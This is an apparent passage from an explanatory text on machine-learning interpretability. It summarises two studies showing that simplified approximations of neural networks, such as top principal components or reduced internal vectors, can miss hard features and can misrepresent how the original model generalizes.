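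Simplifications can also hide common behaviour if it involves directions with little variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained a small network to detect an easy and a hard feature of its input. With only the top two principal components of its internal vectors, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to recover the hard feature.

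An approximation that closely matches a network on familiar data may match it less well on other data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal vectors. The simplified models matched the originals more closely on inputs like those used in training than on inputs that required systematic generalization. Sometimes the original generalized and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version generalized better. In the second case, an explanation based on the simplified model would suggest that the original follows a rule more reliably than it does.
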